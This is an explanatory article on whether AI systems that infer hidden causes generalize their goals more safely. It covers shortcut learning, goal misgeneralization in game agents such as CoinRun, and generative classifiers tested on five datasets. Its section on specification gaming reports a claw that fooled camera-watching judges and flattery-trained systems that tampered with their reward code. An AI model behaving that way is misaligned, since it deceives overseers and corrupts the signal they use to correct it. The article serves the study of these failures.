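# Do AI systems that explain their inputs by hidden causes generalize their goals more safely?

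## Hidden causes, direct mappings and goals that fail to transfer

A machine learning system learns from examples how to turn an input into an answer. Most image classifiers learn a direct mapping from pixels to labels, and their training doesn't require them to model how the picture came about. Other systems learn a model of how their inputs arise. They reach an answer by inferring what could have produced an observation, such as the animal in a photograph, the author of a text or the wishes behind a person's choices. The difference matters to AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, because many systems behave well in the conditions of their training and badly in new ones. A system that infers causes might keep to its intended goal when conditions change, but whether it does depends on details that the usual label for such systems, "generative", doesn't specify.

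### A cow on a beach

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that image classifiers can fail to recognize familiar animals in new settings. A commercial image tagger labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The main experiment used pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier got 19% of the animals wrong at camera locations it had trained on and 41% at new locations, although the species were the same. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, so a gap remained even with most of the background gone.

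A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it is used in. Inputs from the new conditions are called *out-of-distribution*. The cow's body is a *core feature* because it determines the right answer, while grass is a *spurious feature*, merely correlated with the right answer in training. A rule that relies on grass is a *shortcut* that works as long as cows stand on grass.

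Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, position or the number of white pixels alone, and testing it on new pictures made in the same way could not show which rule it used. When the researchers moved the objects around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to rely on position.

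The two approaches to classification differ in which probability they learn. Write x for the photograph and y for the label. A *discriminative model* learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given the photograph. A *generative model* of the simplest sort learns p(x|y), the probability of such a photograph given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the *prior*, the probability of the label before anyone looks at the picture, and p(x|y) is the *likelihood*. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each label given the picture. Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier picks the label with the largest product of prior and likelihood.

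Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set has equally many pictures of cows and seals. Of the cows, 98% are on grass and 2% on a beach, while 98% of the seals are on a beach and 2% on grass. A cow's outline is visible in 90% of the cow pictures, and something resembling one appears in 0.1% of the seal pictures. If outline and background vary independently for each animal, a new picture with a cow's outline on a beach has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for "cow" and 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098 for "seal". The posterior probability of "cow" is therefore about 95%. A classifier that uses only the background would label the picture "seal", even though it is correct on 98% of the training pictures.

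A discriminative model that fitted p(y|x) perfectly would also give 95%, so Bayes' rule alone does not favor the generative model. The two differ in what training pushes them to learn. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) describe how a discriminative classifier can fit most examples confidently from the spurious feature, after which little training signal remains to make it learn the core one. A model of p(x|y) has to account for the whole picture, including the cow, so learning only the grass is not enough.

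A generative classifier can still misclassify the cow. If the seal pictures were so blurred that 5% of them seemed to show a cow's outline, the likelihood for "seal" would rise to 0.049 and the posterior for "cow" would drop to 27%. Li and colleagues expect a generative classifier to give more weight to the features that agree most consistently with the label, which helps only when those are the core features.

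They test for two kinds of shift. In a *subpopulation shift*, some groups are rare in training. For example, a well-known set of celebrity photographs includes few blond men, so a hair color classifier trained on it can rely on gender. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst. In a *domain shift*, the source of the data changes, as when a model trained on tissue slides from three hospitals is tested on slides from a fourth.

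### Latent variables and inversion

A *latent variable* is any quantity that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it observes. For a photograph, latent variables can include the label, an object's shape and position, and the direction of the light. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) represents an image as x = f(z), where z is a list of latent variables and f is the process that turns them into the image. The paper divides z into slots, one for each concept, such as an animal or a background.

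A *decoder* is a learned approximation of f that maps latent variables to an image. An *encoder* maps an image to latent variables in a single pass. *Inversion* means finding the latent values that make the decoder reproduce a given image. One method is a search that starts from the encoder's guess. The system decodes the latent values, measures the squared difference between the result and the given image, adjusts the values to reduce that difference, and repeats.

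Search matters when the encoder's guess is poor. For example, if a system's training pictures showed penguins only in snow, its encoder may return the wrong latent values for a penguin in a desert. A decoder that builds images from separate animal and background parts may still be able to generate the combination, and if so, search can find the right values.

In *Vision as Bayesian inference*, Yuille and Kersten (2006) treat seeing as inference from an image back to its causes, an old idea associated with the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. They favor *analysis by synthesis*, in which cues in the image suggest hypotheses and a generative model checks each one against the image. A related program, *inverse graphics*, tries to recover a description of a scene from which graphics software could redraw it. Kulits, Feng and colleagues (2024) trace this program to 1974 in *Re-Thinking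 Inverse Graphics With Large Language Models*. The hope is that a system that has to account for both the animal and the sand in an image will still find the animal against an unfamiliar background.

### What "generative" can mean

The word covers at least three properties:

- a training objective: the system learns to model the whole input, not only the label;
- a structure: the system has separate latent variables for separate causes;
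- a procedure at the time of use: the system searches for the causes that reproduce the input.

A system can have one of these without the others. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning separate latent variables from unlabeled data is impossible without *inductive biases*, which are assumptions built into the model that the data must satisfy. Training on whole images therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn one variable for the cow and another for the meadow.

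A model can also produce structured output without modeling its input. Kulits and colleagues trained a language model to look at an image and write code listing each object's shape, size, color and position. The code names the causes explicitly, but the model writes it one piece of text at a time and never compares a redrawn scene with the image.

Yuille and Kersten stress that Bayesian inference does not require analysis by synthesis. Brady and colleagues classify systems by procedure alone, calling a system generative only if it gets its representation by inverting a learned decoder. The same trained network can therefore be generative or non-generative depending on how it is run. Their example is a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce images. On unfamiliar images, they count it as non-generative if only the encoder runs, and as generative if a search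 then inverts the decoder.

| System | Models the whole input in training | Separate latents for separate causes | Searches at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier | No | No | No |
| Image classifier of Li and colleagues | Yes | No, only the label is explicit | Yes, but only over the possible labels |
| Scene-to-code model of Kulits and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Autoencoder of Brady and colleagues, encoder only | Yes | Yes | No |
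| The same autoencoder with search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A *latent-cause model* is a generative model that produces its answers by inferring the latent variables behind an input. The autoencoder with search is a clear example. The image classifier of Li and colleagues is a minimal one, because it infers only one cause, the label.

### When the skill transfers and the goal does not

A classifier that mistakes a beach for a seal gives a wrong answer, but an agent, a system that takes actions, can keep its skills and use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies this in agents that learn from rewards, including a game agent that ran past the coin it had been trained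 to reach. The paper distinguishes the intended objective, the reward used in training, from the behavioral objective, the reward the agent appears to pursue in the new conditions.

An agent in Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows how a goal that fails to transfer differs from a loss of capability. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and must visit colored spheres in an order it is not told at the start. It gets a reward for visiting the right next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent still steered skillfully around the obstacles,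 but it followed the bot and was penalized repeatedly, even though its inputs included the rewards it was getting.

The reward in that experiment was correct throughout, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from *specification gaming*, where the reward itself is flawed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of a simulated claw that human judges, watching through a camera, rewarded for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes an incorrect specification from an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data but lead to different behavior later. The two problems can combine. The DeepMind paper cites an experiment in which AI systems trained where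 flattering the user was rewarded occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their reward.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it *goal-environment ambiguity* when two goals produce the same behavior in training but not outside it, and proves that training under such ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization. Misgeneralization can also occur when the training data contains enough information to separate the goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Apples earned reward and shields never did, but monsters were nearly always around, so gathering shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all destroyed, yet the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches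 without monsters, behaved as intended.

"Goal" here describes behavior. The definition Shah and colleagues use does not require a system to have a desire or an inner representation of a goal. It fits agents better than classifiers because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, capability and goal are hard to separate in a system that only labels things. Results on image classifiers are therefore indirect evidence about goals, since they test whether a system can still recognize an object, not what it will do after recognizing it.

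### Three conditions

For the inference of hidden causes to keep a system on its intended goal, three conditions have to hold:

1. The system represents what the goal is about.
2. It infers that thing correctly after a distribution shift.
3. Its goal refers to that thing, and not to something that merely went along with it in training.

A goal is hardest to represent when it concerns human values. The essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that people mostly care about latent variables in their models of the world. For example, they want a stranger to be happy, not merely to look happy. An AI system's model of the world may contain no matching variable, and some things people care about, such as the happiness of ghosts, may not correspond to anything real.

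Correct inference after a shift needs assumptions that training data cannot supply. Brady and colleagues note that two image-making processes can produce the same images for every combination of concepts in the training set and different images for all the others. No number of training images would then be enough to identify the right process. A model can also be *mis-specified*, which means that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Its posterior can then assign high probability to a wrong answer.

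Better inference helps least with the last condition. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned *world model*, which predicts how the environment changes and responds to actions, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model also lets the agent plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

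*The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI system that has people rank possible worlds based on pictures. People rank worlds where mass graves are in the news near the bottom, but they don't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The system infers that people prefer killings to go unreported. Such a system could have accurate latent variables for both killings and news reports and still learn a goal based on the reports.

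### Predictable is not the same as safe

Evidence that latent-cause models behave more predictably in new conditions would not by itself be evidence that they are safer, because a model can be predictably wrong. If a classifier labels every cow on a beach a seal, anyone who knows that rule can predict its errors.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same task many times and split its error into squared bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. An agent that pursued one wrong goal every time would have only bias. In their tests of language models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. They expect failures on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong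 goal. However, variance's share can rise while the total error falls, and it does not measure how much harm an error does.

The agent among the spheres earned a heavily negative score by following the wrong bot, while standing still or moving at random would usually have earned zero or one. An agent with intact skills and a wrong goal can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, as Langosco and colleagues point out, so making it more consistent would make it more harmful.

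Predictability is still useful, because developers who can foresee a wrong goal can test for it and change the training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict agents' choices from their training history. In its experiments, agents are trained to seek one object, or two objects in successive stages, then placed in front of two objects to see how often they choose each. A prediction can be correct even when the agent chooses the wrong object.

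## A game agent that ignored the coin it was rewarded for

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents trained on some levels could play others. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with moving and stationary obstacles in between. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like, and an agent can't do well on new ones by memorizing a few routes.

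Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced goal misgeneralization in the game. Their agent was a neural network that mapped the screen image directly to an action, so it is a baseline that a latent-cause model would have to improve on.

### The coin and the wall

The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. They then tested it, with no further training, on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

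An agent that simply runs right will hit many coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that switched randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

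The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The network also estimated future reward, an output that guides training but does not choose the actions. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it across 950 images. The same training had produced two different substitutes for the coin, "go right" in the agent's actions and "be at the wall" in its reward estimate.

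When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often, and raising that percentage reduced the problem further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

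Other games need more variety than that. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

### Whether the agent represented the coin

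An agent could ignore the coin because its goal referred to something else or because its network didn't represent coins at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) encountered this question in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* while trying to fix the problem. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method Langosco and colleagues used, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played such levels and could ask the expert which move to make. The researchers ran each version of the experiment on 1,000 generated levels.

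They first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its score, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. They then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those seen in training. One version checked the screen image, and another the agent's internal features, which are the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. The second version did better, but only about as well as asking at random moments, and its requests showed no relation to a coin in the middle of the level.

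To see how much room for improvement remained, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies on the test levels. Both chose between the agent's move and the expert's at each step, but one received the screen image and the other only the agent's internal features.

| What the helper policy received | Requests for help when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
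| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that received the image had learned to respond to the coin. The helper that received the internal features asked more often when there was no coin. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels were, which is a good strategy for a system that cannot detect coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not capture the coin. If so, the agent failed the first of the three conditions, because its goal could not refer to something it did not represent. This could happen because the agent could locate the reward in training from the wall alone.

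But this evidence is indirect. The features could have contained the coin's position in a form the helper did not learn to use, especially since asking near ledges worked well. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed somewhat fewer coins than it would have if it could not see them, so it may have had some sensitivity to them.

*Understanding RL Vision* describes another CoinRun agent, trained on the ordinary game for about 2 billion time steps. One feature in a middle layer of its network responded to coins and raised the agent's estimate of future reward. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated this feature, and the agent's estimated chance of success briefly rose from 95% to 98%. Yet when researchers later tested the same agent on levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin too. A network can evidently contain a coin detector, at least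 for coins in the usual place, without the agent pursuing coins.

The separation between representation and goal is clearest in one of the maze agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. In a middle layer of its network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly matches the maze's layout. The 11 channels tracked the cheese even in places where it had never been in training.

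These channels also affected what the agent did. When the researchers replaced the numbers in them with numbers from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with only 11% when the numbers came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

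Even so, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the empty corner in others. Three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the junction, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This agent represented the cheese and located it in new conditions, but its behavior also depended on the corner. One plausible reason it represented its target better than the coin agent did is that the cheese moved during training, so the agent had to look for it.

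Generative training may not solve the coin agent's problem. A model has to draw the coin to reproduce the whole screen, but the coin covers very few pixels. Trinh and colleagues suggest this may be why the anomaly detector got little from the screen image. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* saw images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in total. If the coin covered 16 of them, a model that left it out could still get 99.6% of the pixels right, and it could reduce its error more by improving the background than by drawing the coin.

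When the coin is always next to the wall, a model can generate both from one latent variable for "end of the level", so it doesn't need a separate variable for the coin. Some game agents are built to model each object separately, which makes a variable for the coin more likely, but these agents still have to learn which of their variables the reward depends on.

### Two explanations of the same reward

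Suppose a latent-cause model does represent both the coin and the right end of the level, and treats the source of the reward as one more hidden cause to infer. It has two hypotheses, "reward comes from the coin" and "reward comes from the right end". In each training level, the agent reaches the right end, touches the coin and gets the reward. Let both hypotheses give this outcome a probability of 0.99 (all the numbers in this example are invented). After 100,000 levels:

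posterior odds = prior odds × (0.99 / 0.99)^100,000 = prior odds

If the model initially assigned a 30% probability to the coin being the intended goal, perhaps because "go right" is simpler, it still assigns 30% at the end. It learned a lot about jumping over lava, but the levels contained no evidence about which of the two goals was intended.

If we add one level where the coin is in the middle and the agent gets the reward as soon as it touches the coin, the odds that reward comes from the coin rise from 3:7 to about 42:1, a probability of 97.7%. The odds rise by a factor of 99 because this outcome has a probability of 0.99 if reward comes from the coin and 0.01 if it comes from the right end. If the two hypotheses had started out equally likely, the odds would now be 99:1.

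When the coin appears in the middle of a level, a model that holds both hypotheses can work out that they imply different actions, and it can ask for guidance or act cautiously. This is an advantage over a network that has only learned to run right, which cannot detect the conflict. But however good the model's inference is, it cannot work out from its training data which goal its developers meant.

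Armstrong and colleagues built a system that uses such a warning. It collected images, without reward information, from 50 levels with moved coins and compared them with images from training. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end. An agent trained on the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of new levels. In another version, a person supplied the information missing from the original training levels by looking at one picture for each candidate and picking the right one. An agent trained on that choice got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how well it would find the right candidates in a setting with many more possible goals.

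A language model can also identify the ambiguity. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a description of the maze game and examples of an agent's routes, and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, its answer included the fact that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then had it compare pairs of routes from mazes with the cheese in random places, and trained a reward model on these comparisons. They used the reward model to continue training the agent in the original mazes.

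This helped for most of the training regions tested, but not for the smallest, where the cheese was always in the corner. A reward model that could score the two goals differently would have had no opportunity to do so in those mazes.

Adding a few levels that separate the goals may not be enough to fix this in ordinary reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyze an agent trained to maximize average reward. Because training never finds the perfect policy, they assume it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within a small margin of the best. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels separate the two goals, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the maximum reward. With a margin of 2%, training can end with that agent. A Bayesian model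 that considers both hypotheses can learn a lot from one unusual level, even though that level barely changes an average over thousands.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training levels. It selects levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible in that level. If the agent ignores the cheese, regret is highest where the cheese is far from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. The researchers proved that an agent trained to near-perfection in this way cannot misgeneralize on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. In their experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases. The guarantee also requires that developers can create levels in which the goals call for different behavior, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

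### What decides when the data do not

When several goals fit the training data equally well, the inductive biases of the network and the training method determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, choosing color over shape even though its reward had not favored either.

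Jason Brown and Edward Young studied these biases on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026. They trained 298 agents to find colored shapes in small mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair. Some of the colors and shapes were new to the agents.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Leaving out near-ties, they were right for 89.73% of the pairs. An agent's choices in new situations therefore largely follow a stable ranking, but this result doesn't measure how well anyone could have predicted those choices from the agent's training.

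Brown and Young built a simple model in which training raises the value of the goal object's features, at a different rate for each feature. The model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% when they left out attempts in which the agent reached neither object. Those figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its average error was only slightly larger on held-out agents.

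Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The two experiments used different networks and different objects, so neither supports a general rule that agents prefer shape or color. But they show that developers could be wrong about which feature an agent follows, even in a game with few features.

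Early goals also persisted. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Each agent came from a single training run in a simple maze, so the exact strengths of these preferences may not carry over to other systems. The persistence matters for the third condition because a correct reward in the last stage of training does not erase what an agent learned to pursue earlier.

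### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

Some AI safety researchers dislike the term "misgeneralization" because it suggests that an agent had the intended goal and then extended it wrongly to new situations, when it may never have had that goal. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants. People who use contraception were never trying to maximize their descendants, so they have not misunderstood that goal.

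The objection is partly that the word suggests a misunderstood concept, which would lead people to expect less of the problem in more intelligent systems. But a system could understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else, and greater intelligence would not help with that.

Defenders of the term reply that "goal" here only describes behavior. During training, both "gets the coin" and "goes to the right end" described the CoinRun agent well. Only the second description still held after the coin was moved. The "mis" in "misgeneralization" means that the behavior differed from what the developers wanted, as when a programmer says that software did the wrong thing.

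The reply justifies using the word, but the objection still affects which remedy to choose. If Trinh and colleagues are right, the coin agent first needs some representation of the coin. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied already tracks the cheese, so better perception alone would not stop it from going to the corner.

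## Generative classifiers on five datasets with misleading features

Classifiers give a cleaner test of whether modeling the whole input helps than game agents do, because researchers can train generative and discriminative models on the same examples and count the mistakes. Li and colleagues did this on five standard datasets.

The datasets are:

- Waterbirds: photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, and the background usually matches it in training.
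- CelebA: the celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. The label is whether the hair is blond.
- Camelyon: the tissue slides, tested at a new hospital. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides can mislead a classifier.
- FMoW: satellite images, tested on a later period and scored on the region where the classifier does worst.
- CivilComments: online comments, labeled toxic or not. Mentions of a religion, race or gender can mislead a classifier.

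### How the classifiers choose a label

For images, Li and colleagues used a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove random noise from pictures. Theirs also received the label during training, so it learned to remove noise from pictures of each class. It worked on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with four numbers in each. Classifying a picture x takes six steps:

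1. Draw random noise ε and mix it with the picture: x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where a sets how much of the picture remains.
2. Give the network the noisy picture and one candidate label, and let it predict the noise.
3. Compute the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.
4. Repeat this with new noise, 100 times in all for most of the datasets, and average the errors.
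5. Do the same for every other label, using the same 100 draws of noise.
6. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The average error stands in for the likelihood p(x|y), which a diffusion model can't compute exactly. When noise hides half of a waterbird, the label "waterbird" helps the network fill in the right bill and feet. With the label "landbird", it will tend to fill in the wrong ones and make a larger error.

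For text, the researchers used a language model, which predicts each word (more exactly, each *token*, a word or piece of one) from those before it. They put a special token for the label at the start of every comment, so that the model learned to predict the comment given its label:

log p(x|y) = log p(x₁|y) + log p(x₂|x₁, y) + … + log p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y)

To classify a new comment, they ran the model once with each label token and chose the label that made the comment most probable. For example, the words of an invented three-word comment might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.3 after the "toxic" token, and 0.1, 0.01 and 0.3 after the "not toxic" token. The comment is then twice as likely under "toxic". The model had to predict all three words, although only the middle one affected the choice of label.

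### The scores

Li and colleagues compared these generative classifiers with discriminative ones, which were ResNets (a common type of image network) for images and a Transformer encoder for text. They trained every classifier from scratch and chose the training settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data. They didn't use any knowledge of the misleading feature, since developers often don't know in advance which feature will mislead a model.

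The first number in each cell of the table is accuracy on ordinary test data. The second is worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it is accuracy on data from the new hospital. The class-balanced classifier is a discriminative classifier trained on equal numbers of examples of each label.

| Dataset | Standard classifier | Class-balanced classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
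| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier had the best second number on all five datasets. It also beat two other methods that give more weight to the examples a first network gets wrong. Its advantage varied widely. It was about 47 points on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it was half a point over simple class balancing.

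On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4% with the generative classifier, but ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. A moderation service might reasonably reject that tradeoff, since it means 108 more mistakes in every 1,000 ordinary comments.

Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary data are usually also more accurate after a shift, so the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other for many training runs. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers were more accurate after the shift than discriminative ones with the same ordinary accuracy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds of model followed the same trend line. The largest gain in the table, on Waterbirds, therefore came from a model that was more accurate on both ordinary and shifted data, and the plot provides no separate evidence that it relied less on the background.

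The generative image model was also much bigger, with 395 million parameters compared with 26 million for the smallest ResNet. Size doesn't seem to explain the result, though, because larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. For text, the generative model was the smaller of the two.

Outside data may explain part of the generative classifiers' advantage. The diffusion models were trained from scratch, but the network that compressed images for them had already been trained on other images. When the researchers replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset alone, accuracy on images from the new hospital in the Camelyon dataset rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above the best discriminative method's 32.9%.

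### Why a shortcut stops a classifier from learning

Training changes a network's parameters to reduce its error, and the *gradient* gives the direction and size of the change. For a discriminative classifier with two labels, the gradient on the score that decides between them has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The gradient therefore has size 0.5 for an example with p = 0.5, but only 0.01 for one with p = 0.99.

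Suppose 98 of 100 cows stand on grass and the other two on sand, and a classifier predicts "cow" with 99% confidence when it sees grass and 1% when it sees sand. The errors that drive further training then add up to about 1 for the 98 cows on grass and about 2 for the two on sand. A large network can correct the errors on sand by memorizing those two photographs. After that, training does almost nothing to teach it what a cow looks like, even though it has 98 good pictures of one.

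A model of p(x|y) doesn't run out of things to learn in this way, because it can always predict some part of the input a little better. Li and colleagues measured gradients during training on CivilComments, using toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the average gradient for the majority quickly fell toward zero, while the gradient for the minority started high and then decayed too. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and these rose slightly.

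These measurements fit the explanation but can't establish it, because a persistent gradient might change how the model handles spelling or punctuation and have little to do with toxicity.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers used the same language model but moved the label token from the start of the comment to the end. The model then learned to predict the text without the label, which is p(x), and then the label from the text, which is p(y|x). Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% with the label at the start and 35.4% with it at the end, almost the same as the 35.7% of a model trained on p(y|x) alone. This suggests that modeling the whole input is not enough to prevent shortcuts.

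The result is odd at first sight, because both versions describe the same thing:

p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y) = p(x, y)

Perfect models of either kind would give the same answer, as with the cow on the beach, but real networks learn these probabilities imperfectly, and the order of the label and the comment affects where they go wrong. A network that gets the label last can model every word of the comment and still rely on a shortcut to predict the label. If the label comes first, the network has to use it to help predict the words.

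This matters beyond classification because language models normally work in the label-last order, reading a question and then producing an answer. Li and colleagues therefore describe current methods for tasks such as code completion and reasoning as discriminative. Training a language model on whole documents is thus not, by itself, a reason to expect its answers to avoid shortcuts.

The experiment exaggerates the practical advantage. The generative model leads by 26 points in the experiment, but by only 8 points over the discriminative text classifier in the table, which had a different architecture and reached 53.3%.

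### A worked example with two features

Li and colleagues also studied a case simple enough to calculate by hand. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve centered on y with standard deviation s. The spurious feature equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the other 10%.

The generative method is *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which fits a bell curve to the features of each class, with the same spread for both classes, and picks the class under which the observed features are more probable. When the features vary independently within a class, this amounts to adding them up with weights:

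weight = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

With unlimited data, the core feature has averages of +1 and −1 and a variance of s², so its weight is 2/s². The spurious feature has averages of +0.8 and −0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4.

If s = 0.15, the core feature's weight is about 88.9. For an example with y = +1 and a misleading spurious feature of −1, LDA is right when 88.9 times the core feature exceeds 4.4. This requires a core feature above 0.05. The core feature averages 1 and is rarely far from it, so LDA is almost always right.

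If s = 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to about 5.6, while the spurious feature's weight stays at 4.4. For LDA to be right when the spurious feature misleads, the core feature must now exceed 0.8, which happens in only 63% of those cases. A classifier that ignored the spurious feature would be right 95% of the time in both groups. LDA is right 96% of the time overall, which is one point better, but it is 32 points worse where the spurious feature misleads.

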